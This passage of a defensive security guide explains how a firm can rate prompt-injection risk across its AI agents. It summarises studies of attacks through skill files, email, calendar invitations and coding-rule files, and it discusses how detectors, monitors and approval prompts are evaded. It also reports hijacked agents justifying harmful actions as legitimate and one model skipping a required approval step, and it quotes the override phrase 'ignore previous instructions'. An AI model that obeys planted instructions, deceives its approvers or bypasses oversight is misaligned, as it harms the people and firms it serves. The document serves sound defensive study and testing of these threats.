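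Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, compared three channels that are closer to the invented firm's: skill files, email from apparently trusted senders, and web pages. They wrote 120 cases in five kinds of workplace, 40 for each channel. Each case was a 64-turn conversation in which the agent met the planted content only after more than 40 turns of normal work. They tested five models on OpenClaw and also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other harnesses, Nanobot and NVIDIA's NemoClaw.

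| Model and harness | Skill | Email | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |

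On OpenClaw, skills were the most dangerous channel for all five models, followed by email and then web pages. On Nanobot, email overtook skills with the same model. The Nanobot percentages match whole numbers out of 24 cases but not out of 40, so the reversal probably reflects 15 successful cases for email against 12 for skills. That difference gives a firm reason not to assume that one harness's order will hold on another, but it is too small to establish the order on Nanobot.

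Wei and colleagues ran every case three times and reported the majority outcome, which isn't the same as a success rate per attempt. An attack that works 30% of the time would succeed in at least two of three trials with probability 21.6%, but it would succeed at least once with probability 65.7%, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs only one success.

The results also differ by harmful action. Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the relevant cases but never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action. So a rate measured for one action can't be used in an inventory row where the reachable action is different.

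The closest evidence on the coding agent's instruction files comes from AIShellJack, a test framework that first appeared in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). As Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, the framework places one of 314 payloads in a file of coding rules, gives the assistant an ordinary programming task, and records which commands the assistant runs. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods that range from scouting a target to stealing its data. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84% on the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and were similar across programming languages. The tests used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the risk with a newer model is probably lower.

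These studies can help a firm decide which rows to test first, but it shouldn't copy their rates into its inventory. Attacks through skill files succeeded 55.0% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 in one study, and attacks through text-only skills succeeded 3.3% of the time on Opus 4.6 in another. The models account for some of that gap, and so does the study design, because Wei and colleagues refined their attacks repeatedly and sometimes spread the harmful instruction over several files.

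### What developers report for each surface

Some developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic reports them by surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in, such as a code repository, a browser or a desktop.

The same model can be much easier to attack through one surface than another. Citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. A firm that used Opus 4.6 for both kinds of work would have needed a very different rating for each.

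Newer models resist injection much better. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, single attempts against that model's computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6 under the same settings. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported large gains in resistance over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two of the figures: browser attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

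A team needs to know what such a number measures before using it. Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance would be about 0.13% for each one. Anthropic tested browser attacks on the earlier Opus 4.5 with an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, but reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded, which was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. An attacker who keeps trying would succeed more often than 1.4% of the time, so the two figures don't show that Opus 5 is slightly worse than Opus 4.5.

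Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself, on its own models, and the browser result applies to its own software. The OpenClaw results suggest that another harness could produce different rates. A system card with strong results supports a lower provisional rating, with "developer's test, different harness" in the evidence column.

### Repeated attempts and tests with no successes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

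chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. At p = 1% and n = 50, it is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the attacker has a 39.5% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 63.4%. Even a low success rate per attempt can therefore be a serious problem on a channel where the attacker can retry freely.

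If all 100 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 100 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100 is 4.8%), so 3% is roughly the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. For other test sizes, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 1.5% for the 200 failed coding attempts on Opus 4.6. At a true rate of 1.5%, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that a rate is below 1% at the same confidence level, a team needs 299 attempts without a success.

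The limit also applies only to attacks like those tested, so the test should include several kinds of attack, some of them tuned to the defence in place.

The assumption that attempts are independent often fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Assuming independence, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

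The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 47% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 4.7%, but even 100 attempts at each will succeed in only one scenario. Whenever the success rate varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the chance of eventual success.

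The formula can understate the chance of success when attackers learn between attempts. Someone who sees which messages got a response can improve the next one, so the 50th attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. The formula overstates the chance for an attacker who sends the same text 50 times, because a model that ignored it once is likely to ignore it again. The best remedy is to measure success at the number of attempts that matters, as Gray Swan did, and to use the formula only where such a test would cost too much.

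### From rates to low, medium and high

The rating can now be defined by the chance that an attacker who can write to the channel succeeds at least once with the attempts available in a month. Low means below 10%, medium means 10% to 50%, and high means above 50%. A firm could choose other boundaries, provided it uses the same ones for every row. Under the independence formula, the 10% and 50% boundaries correspond to the following success rates per attempt.

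| Attempts available in a month | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | 10% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 10 | Below 1% | 1% to 6.7% | Above 6.7% |
| 100 | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.7% | Above 0.7% |

The number of attempts should come from facts about the channel, such as a limit on tickets per customer or the number of files a supplier normally uploads. It shouldn't depend on an assumption that somebody will notice the failures, because detection has its own column. If the test includes user action, the rate already accounts for it. For the mail assistant, for example, a tester plays the employee and asks an ordinary question, and only messages the assistant reads count as attempts.

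A row without a test should start with a rating of high and "untested" in the evidence column. That rating may be too high for some rows, but the owner can correct it by running the test. A low rating on a busy channel takes many test attempts to justify. If an attacker can make 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be below 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

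In this invented example, the firm moved all three agents to a newer model at the end of September, so the 30% success rate in its original email row no longer applied. It then made 200 new injection attempts on each channel, planting the text there directly. The results and attempt limits below are also invented.

| Channel | Success rate per attempt | Attempts in a month | Chance of at least one success | Exploitability |
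|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | 2% | 100 | 86.7% | High |
| Calendar invitations | 5% | 100 | 99.4% | High |
| Shared files | 4% | 10 | 33.5% | Medium |
| Issue text | 1% | 50 | 39.5% | Medium |
| Repository instruction files | 10% | 5 | 41.0% | Medium |
| Third-party tool descriptions | 25% | 5 | 76.3% | High |
| Ticket text | 2% | 20 | 33.2% | Medium |
| Attachments | 6% | 20 | 71.0% | High |

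Email bodies keep their high rating even though the new model cut the success rate from 30% to 2%, because outsiders can send so many messages. Ticket text has the same 2% rate but a lower rating, since the support system accepts only 20 tickets a month from each customer. If a customer could easily open more accounts, that limit would offer little protection and ticket text would be rated high too.

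The instruction-file rating probably understates the risk. The firm counted five new versions of the file a month, but the coding agent reads each version in every session. Counting each version once ignores the added risk from repeated readings, but multiplying the attempts by the number of sessions would exaggerate it because the readings aren't independent. A better test would leave one planted version in place for 20 sessions and record whether any session ended in the harmful action.

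The issue-text rating is the least certain of the eight. Its 1% success rate comes from two successes in 200 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 3.6%. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 84%, so the rating could be low, medium or high. The firm enters medium, adds the range to the evidence column, and makes issue text the first channel to test further.

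## Rating whether an attack would be noticed

A "high" detectability rating can mean that a row needs urgent attention or that it can wait, because security teams and reliability engineers define detectability differently.

In OWASP's 2017 list of web risks, detectability refers to finding the weakness. OWASP's general Risk Rating Methodology, on which the list draws, includes the question, "How easy is it for this group of threat agents to discover this vulnerability?" By contrast, NPTEL's *What is Design FMEA?*, an engineering lecture, describes detection in FMEA as a control's ability to detect a failure or its cause "before the component goes to end/next user".

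The scales add to the confusion, partly because FMEA's runs in the opposite direction to OWASP's. OWASP's 2017 web list averages detectability with exploitability and prevalence, then multiplies the result by impact. Security misconfiguration scores 3 on each of the averaged factors and 2 on impact, for a total of 6.0. If it were hard to find, its detectability would be 1 and its total 4.7. A team that took detectability to mean "we would notice the attack" might give its best-monitored system a 3, which would raise that system's risk score for being well monitored.

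People who write such lists also confuse noticing an attack with finding a vulnerability. In *Risk factors in all categories need rewrite*, the GitHub user planetlevel pointed out that a draft of OWASP's 2023 list for web APIs mostly described detectability as spotting exploits through logs, although the scoring method meant finding vulnerabilities. The secure-coding rules for Java from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) have a "Detectable" column. Of two rules with the same severity and likelihood, the detectable one has a priority of 12 and the other has 6, presumably because a flaw that software can find is cheaper to fix.

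An inventory should rate discoverability and detection in separate columns. Discoverability is how easily an attacker or tester can find the weakness. A high discoverability rating makes a row more urgent, while a high detection rating makes it less urgent.

### Discoverability and the skills scanner

It is easy to guess that a mail assistant reads mail, but harder to find out that a particular skill passes web text to a command line. Scanner results are good evidence about that second kind of weakness because an attacker can run the same scanner as the defender.

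*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for agent skills. A language model reads the whole skill, including any scripts and settings, without running it. For each problem, the model gives a category, severity, explanation and quotation of the passage responsible. The scanner drops any finding whose quotation does not appear in the skill. In a second pass, the model proposes a patch.

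With Claude Sonnet 5, the scanner located the planted attack in all 345 test skills. This probably overstates how well the scanner works, because the researchers had chosen Sonnet 5 for its performance on 165 of those skills and made the other 180 by planting attacks in 20 skills where the scanner had found nothing wrong. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scanner located 97.0% of the attacks in the set of 165 and 91.7% in the set of 180.

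They then scanned 954 popular skills from a public catalogue, skills.sh, and the scanner flagged 168 (17.6%). Three reviewers examined 100 of the findings and confirmed 84 by majority. These were weaknesses that careless authors could have left, such as excessive permissions or unsafe handling of outside text, and not deliberate attacks.

To test whether such weaknesses could be exploited, Mecca and colleagues attacked five of the flagged skills in a container, an isolated environment with only the tools each skill needed. They planted the attacks in material the skills were designed to read, including tickets and web pages, rather than altering the skills themselves. They counted an attack only if it had a verifiable effect in the container. They ran each skill with six models, both before and after applying the scanner's patch.

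| Weakness in the skill | Models on which the attack worked | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gives open access to a logged-in browser session | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Runs web content as shell commands | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Runs code from outside contributors | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Puts a request's text into a shell command unchecked | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Forwards a login credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

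Before the patches, 13 of 30 attacks worked, and afterwards three did. Of those 13, one was on GPT-5.6 Sol, one was on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 11 were on Kimi K3 and two DeepSeek models. None worked on Sonnet 5. The researchers selected the five skills to cover different weaknesses, so 13 in 30 is not an estimate for flagged skills in general. But the number of models on which an attack worked ranged from zero to five depending on the skill, so a scanner's flag belongs under discoverability and is weak evidence of exploitability.

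A team can rate discoverability high if a public scanner or advisory identifies the weakness, or if an outsider can find it by using the agent. The invented firm rates ticket text high because a customer can send test tickets and read the replies. It gives a low rating to the two-step route from tickets to the coding agent's instruction files because customers can't see that the coding agent exists. A low rating can justify fixing another row first, but it shouldn't reduce the exploitability rating, because one former employee or leaked document could reveal the route.

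### Where an attack can be seen

A monitor can check for an attack at five points between the arrival of the planted text and the investigation afterwards. Checking later reveals more of what the attack does but leaves less time to stop it.

| Point | What a monitor sees | What it can miss | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | The planted text | New wording, or formats it cannot read | Before the agent reads it |
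| Model behaviour | The model's reasoning or internal state | Hijacks that leave no sign in either | Between reading and acting |
| Tool call | The tool and its parameters | Harmful calls that resemble normal ones | Just before the action |
| Outgoing data | What is leaving and where it is going | Disguised data, and harm inside the firm | As the loss begins |
| Log review | The whole sequence of events | Anything the system did not log | Hours or weeks later |

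Filters on incoming content are popular with researchers because they need no changes to the agent. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 11 describe such filters. Some use a large language model to judge the content, which requires an extra model call, and others use a smaller, faster classifier. Only six of the 41 defences locate the attack within a message. With the rest, an employee may lose the whole of a supplier's long report because of one suspicious sentence.

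Monitoring the model's behaviour leaves very little time to catch an attack. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, planted instructions in the data read by banking agents, which were built on nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When an attack succeeded, the agent made the harmful call in the step right after reading the instructions in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Its written reasoning contained words of suspicion or refusal in fewer than 9% of cases, so a monitor that searched for such words would have missed most of these attacks.

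The models in the container tests flagged attacks more often. For two of the five skills, all six called the planted content suspicious or unsafe in their transcripts, but some then carried out the attack anyway. A monitor that paused the agent at the first such remark could have prevented those attacks. Transcript monitoring is therefore worth testing on a newer model, even though it would have achieved little on the older ones.

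A monitor can compare each tool call with the user's request, but it has to check details such as a payment's recipient and amount as well as the tool's name. In Zhu and colleagues' hijacked runs, the agent's first action after reading the planted text differed from the normal one in only 8% to 48% of cases, probably because many attacks used a tool the task needed anyway, with different details.

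Even a careful comparison works less well when the user's request leaves the details to the material. If an employee asks the mail assistant to "deal with the supplier's message", the correct recipient and attachment may appear only in that message. Wang and colleagues found that monitors of this kind can cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and that some protect the agent by refusing complex tasks early on.

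A monitor on outgoing data can hold any message that would send a confidential file to a new address, without having to recognise the attack. But controls on outgoing data can fail, as they did against EchoLeak, and they don't help if the harm is a deleted folder or a false refund.

Log review draws on the most complete evidence. A reviewer can connect a customer's ticket to the issue the support agent wrote and then to a command the coding agent ran, a link that no monitor at a single point would detect. The logs help only if someone reads them. On OWASP's general scale for intrusion detection, where higher is worse, logs that someone reviews score 3, logs that nobody reviews score 8, and no logs score 9.

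### How detectors perform in tests

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so neither number is much use alone.

| Detector | Attacks found | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer, with Sonnet 5 | 100% | 34.6% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with Sonnet 5 | 98.8% to 99.4% | 42.4% |
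| Cisco Skill Scanner, with Sonnet 5 | 78.8% to 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Probes of nine models' internal states | 85.7% to 100% | 5% |

A scanner counts as finding an attack only if it points to the planted passage. Cisco's scanner flagged all 165 skills from the existing benchmark, but it flagged about a fifth of them for something other than the attack, such as missing metadata. Without a language model, it detected the attack in one of the 165, and only because the text contained the stock phrase "ignore previous instructions".

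The false alarm rates are less comparable. The figures for SkillSpector and Skill Scanner come from a separate benchmark, SkillTrustBench, whose settings may differ. Mecca and colleagues describe SkillSecurer's rate as lower, but the rate they use is the 14.9% of its findings that reviewers rejected. A fairer comparison would use the share of supposedly harmless skills it flagged, which was 45 of 130, or 34.6%. Most of those flags pointed to real weaknesses, so they are useful to a team looking for flaws to fix. For a team looking for attacks, all the flags are false alarms, because the reviewers found nothing that looked malicious.

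Zhu and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect hijacks from the model's internal states instead of the text. They trained the probes on normal and hijacked runs and applied them as each tool result entered the context. At a setting that allowed 5% false alarms, the probes caught 85.7% to 100% of hijacks. On Qwen3-14B, recall fell from 97.1% to 53.0% when the probe was applied later, as the model was committing to a tool call.

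The same four kinds of attack appeared in the training and test data, so a probe may have learned to recognise those attacks and might miss others. A firm that rents its model from a developer usually can't install a probe, since it has no access to the model's internal states.

Simpler defences did much worse in the same study. The four attacks were direct instructions to change the task, commands to ignore earlier instructions, instructions embedded in records such as transaction notes, and disguised text. With no defence, they hijacked the nine models in 82% to 100% of runs. The researchers reported the effect of six defences on three of these models. Two of the defences, a keyword filter and a second language model acting as judge, were detectors. The other four added a warning, repeated the user's request, paraphrased the outside text or marked it as data.

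Of the 18 combinations of defence and model, 14 had a higher hijack rate than the undefended model and three had the same rate. Only the judge on Mistral-7B lowered the rate, from 99.65% to 99.13%, a difference of three runs in 576. Most of the increases were also small. These models are much easier to hijack than current frontier models, so a judge might still work on the firm's agents. But the results show that installing a detector isn't evidence that attacks will be detected until someone has tested it on the agent in question.

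None of these tests allowed the attacker to keep adjusting an attack until the detector missed it. The recall figures are therefore optimistic for any channel where an attacker can see which attacks get through.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm's agents read 100,000 documents a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector with 95% recall flags 9.5 of the malicious ones on average. If it also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless documents, it produces about 1,000 false alarms. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is then:

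precision = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 999.9) = 0.94%

At three minutes per alert, checking them would take about 50 hours of work a day. Better recall would barely help, because catching all 10 attacks raises precision only to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 documents. By the rule used earlier for tests with no successes, confirming a rate that low would require testing more than 31,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

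Scans of public skills have the same problem. Mecca and colleagues cite a study of 98,380 skills that flagged 4,287 as suspicious and confirmed 157 of those as malicious, a precision of 3.7%.

The firm could reduce the workload by alerting staff only when a flagged document is followed by a risky action. If 2% of harmless flagged documents lead the agent to send something outside the firm, the 1,000 false alarms a day would fall to 20. If 2% of the flagged attacks succeed, there would also be one real hijack about every five days. Only about 1% of alerts would be real, almost the same precision as before, but one person could check 20 alerts in an hour.

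The firm could instead block every flagged document automatically and accept losing 1,000 harmless ones a day. Blocking makes attacks less likely to succeed, so its effect belongs in the exploitability rating and the mitigation status. Counting it under detection as well would credit the firm twice for the same filter.

### People at approval prompts

Many agents ask a person to approve risky tool calls, so noticing an attack at that point depends on the person. The evidence on how well people do this is indirect and not encouraging.

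The expert reviewers in Mecca and colleagues' study had a written explanation of each suspected weakness and the passage responsible. They still split two to one on 29 of the 100 findings from popular skills and 35 of the 87 from supposedly harmless ones. Judging a written finding is different from spotting a live attack, and disagreement doesn't show which reviewer was right. But an employee who sees only "Send this file?" has less information and less time, and nearly every earlier request will have been harmless.

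The agent's explanation can also mislead the person approving its action. In 10.9% of the hijacked runs on Qwen-2.5-14B, the model justified the harmful action as part of the user's task or a similarly legitimate step. An approval prompt should therefore show the recipient, file or command directly from the tool call rather than rely on the agent's summary.

Sometimes the approval prompt never appears. The patch for one of the five attacked skills included an instruction to show a risk warning and wait for the user's agreement, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the script immediately without doing either. A reliable approval step must be built into the software that runs the tools, so that the model cannot skip it.

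A firm can test how well its approval step catches harmful requests by having testers trigger some during ordinary work, using dummy files and accounts. The staff who approve requests should know that these tests happen, but not when. If they reject 8 of 20 harmful requests, the approval step has a recall of 40%. The firm should also count how many legitimate requests they reject, since an employee who rejects everything would have a recall of 100%.

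### From an alert to a stopped loss

An alert prevents a loss only if someone, or some software, acts on it early enough. The detection rate is therefore a product:

share caught in time = share of attacks that raise an alert × share of those alerts acted on before the loss

The invented firm's mail server holds each outgoing message for two minutes and alerts staff if it contains a confidential file. In tests through calendar invitations, this rule raised an alert for 16 of 20 attacks, but staff stopped only four of the messages before the two minutes were up. Only the stopped messages count as detected, so the detection rate is 20% rather than 80%.

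Discovering an attack late still has some value if the attack persists. If a reviewer finds a planted line in a repository instruction file after one session, the first loss has already happened, but deleting the line protects every later session. The firm counts only the first loss in its detection rate and notes the likely clean-up time in the evidence column.

To set the rates, the firm reused the wordings that had worked in its exploitability tests. Using dummy data, it repeated them on each channel until the agent had begun the harmful action 20 times, and counted how many times someone or something stopped the loss. A rate below 30% is low, 30% to 70% is medium, and above 70% is high. All the numbers are invented.

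| Channel | Caught in time | Detection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | 50% | Medium | The filter warns staff about doubtful messages on arrival |
| Calendar invitations | 20% | Low | The only alert comes two minutes before the file leaves |
| Shared files | 25% | Low | The only alert comes two minutes before the file leaves |
| Issue text | 40% | Medium | Developers watching the session sometimes interrupt it |
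| Repository instruction files | 20% | Low | The harm comes in later sessions, which developers watch less closely |
| Third-party tool descriptions | 20% | Low | The tool normally sends data to its publisher |
| Ticket text | 50% | Medium | Refunds wait overnight for a check |
| Attachments | 50% | Medium | Refunds wait overnight for a check |

The three mail channels lead to the same harmful action, but email has at least twice the detection rate of either of the other two. A doubtful email often arrives hours before an employee asks the assistant about it, so staff have time to remove it. When the firm first tested the mail assistant, the filter did not send warnings about doubtful emails, and the firm caught one attack in 13.

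During the exploitability tests, alerts recorded attacks but did not stop them. The success rates therefore include attacks that staff would have caught, so the firm can apply the detection rates to them without counting any alert twice. But the 30% in the original email row left out the one attack that an alert had stopped.

With only 20 attacks per channel, the detection rates are rough estimates. Catching four of the 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%, and catching ten with 27% to 73%. The firm can be fairly confident that no channel has a detection rate of 90%, but it can't be sure that attacks are detected more often in issue text than in calendar invitations.

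The support agent's 50% also combines two harms that staff stopped at very different rates. On each of its two channels, ten of the attacks tried to get a false refund and ten tried to expose another customer's orders. Staff stopped nine of the refunds during the overnight check but only one of the disclosures, because the agent's reply reaches the customer within seconds. The firm records both figures in the evidence column so that nobody reads 50% as the chance of preventing a data leak.

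## Recording the state of each mitigation

An inventory entry of "mitigated: yes" can mislead, because the vendor may have fixed only the route that a researcher reported, leaving the channel exploitable through other routes. A useful entry gives the harmful action that the defence prevents or limits, the size of that effect, and the test that supports the claim.

### One fixed setting in Copilot

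CVE-2025-53773 is the GitHub Copilot flaw, described earlier, that let planted text turn off the assistant's approval prompts. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the original disclosure, Copilot could write files in a project folder, including its own settings file, without asking the user. Once the prompts were off, it could run commands on the developer's machine. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August update.

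The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), scores the flaw 7.8 out of 10. It also includes a code for the state of the repair, which STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) translates as "Official Fix". That label fits the reported route, but Embrace The Red had found other files that Copilot could edit with similar results, including a project's list of automated tasks and the settings that connect it to MCP servers. Other coding agents often keep their settings in the same folder, so one agent could loosen the restrictions on another.

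The August update fixed one instance of a wider class of attack, in which planted text makes an agent edit a file that controls what the agent may do. That fix is not evidence that the whole class is closed. An inventory row covers everything an attacker can do through a channel, so its status has to describe the class.

Matching version numbers against the official record is also risky. The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12, but Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a separate program. A team that relied on the record could wrongly conclude that its copies of Visual Studio Code had never been at risk.

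### Four states and a test for each

The four values of mitigation status need entry tests, so that two people looking at the same row would choose the same one.

| Status | Entry test | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Open | No defence has passed any of the tests below | Nothing screens outside email |
| Reduced | The same attacks succeed less often with the defence than without it | A filter scans incoming mail |
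| Blocked by design | The harmful action fails even if the model obeys every planted instruction | The mail server refuses to send files to outside addresses |
| Removed | The agent cannot read the channel or use the tool, and a trial attempt fails | The assistant has no tool for sending mail |

Testers can check a "blocked by design" claim without fooling a model. They can send the harmful tool call straight to the software that runs the tools, in as many forms as they can think of, and see whether any gets through.

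Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, used a similar worst case to compare defences. They built an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools, and simulated a model that always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack in their library. Defences based on prompts and detectors failed in every episode, largely by definition, since they work by making the model obey less often. The strictest monitor, which allowed only the calls that the user's task needed and restricted where confidential data could go, stopped every severe action.

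Yet in 23.1% of episodes the attacker still achieved something through a permitted call, such as a report with false contents or an approved email with a phishing link. "Blocked by design" therefore applies only to one harmful action, not to a whole channel. If the invented firm stopped the mail assistant from sending files outside the firm, it would have to enter the next-worst action in the row and give that its own status.

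The quality of the software matters too. Of the 33 attack variants that worked without a defence in Aljumaily and colleagues' study, a list of permitted tools would have let through 27. Simple checks on each call's details would have let through 18, more careful checks 6, and the strictest monitor 1. A vendor could describe any of the four as fixed rules that check every tool call.

An approval prompt cannot pass the test either. In the same simulation, a human reviewer with no monitor eventually approved a severe action in every episode, because the obedient model kept submitting requests. A reviewer who never tired still did so in 92.6% of episodes. The simulation assumed how the reviewer would behave, including a 90% chance of catching a first harmful request, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes has the same weakness if requests are unlimited. The inventory therefore lists approvals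 under detection.

The firm records risk acceptance in a separate column, with who accepted the risk, why, and until when, instead of treating it as a fifth status. An open row can be accepted, and a reduced row can still be unacceptable. If the firm wrote "accepted" in the status column, a later reader could not tell whether any defence existed. A wrong status would also distort any score that uses it, such as one from AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agent risks, which gives credit for mitigations.

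Only one of the invented firm's eight rows, email bodies, qualifies for anything better than "open". With the mail filter off, 16 of 200 attempts through email bodies succeeded, compared with 4 of 200 with it on, so that row is "reduced". The filter does not cover calendar invitations or shared files, so those rows stay "open". A reviewer approves each third-party tool when a developer first installs it, but nobody has tested whether the review makes any difference. The hold on outgoing mail and the overnight check on refunds already count under detection.

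The email row also needs a qualification, making its full status "reduced, tested with fixed attacks only". The testers wrote all 200 messages before they saw how the filter worked, and changed none after a failure. The firm did use attacks tuned to the filter in its 14 September test, but on the old model.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

The qualification matters because defences that look nearly perfect against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaking.

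| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |
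| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a test task | Every case tried |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 agent tasks and 629 attack cases. Its fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate for their defence.

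The percentages come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is the best of the 12. They were also measured against well-equipped attackers. The automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a stranger who emails the invented firm learns much less. For the firm's filter, these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

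Limiting attackers' feedback gives little protection. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who had limited information about the target systems. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had earlier bypassed eight defences designed for agents, with a success rate above 50% against each.

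Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and "reduced" is the right status for that kind of benefit. The 2% success rate in the firm's email row measures how often attackers succeed with messages they already have. The firm has no current figure for attackers who study the filter.

### CaMeL and the limits of its guarantee

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to block injections by design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL builds on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use one model to plan and another to read untrusted content.

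Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send Anna the total from a supplier's latest invoice. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to Anna. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. To extract the total, the interpreter passes the invoice text to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. A hidden instruction in the invoice could make the total wrong, but it could not add a step or change the recipient.

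*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that keeping the plan away from the attacker doesn't protect the data by itself. If the employee had asked for a reply to the address in the invoice, the attacker could have chosen that address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy could, for example, block sending a confidential file to an address that came from outside email.

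*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published results for CaMeL. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

The loss in useful work may be larger than seven percentage points. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the work it completed on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper promotes a rival design, but its result is a good reason for a firm to measure the loss on its own tasks, with the policies it intends to use. The firm should also confirm that the checks are on before recording a row as blocked by design, since they are what protects the data.

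CaMeL's guarantee has several exclusions:

- **Misleading text.** An injection can still produce a false summary for a person to read. CaMeL's designers explicitly left this out of scope.
- **Untrusted text from the user.** CaMeL trusts the user's request, so an employee who pastes in a stranger's message gives that message the same trust.
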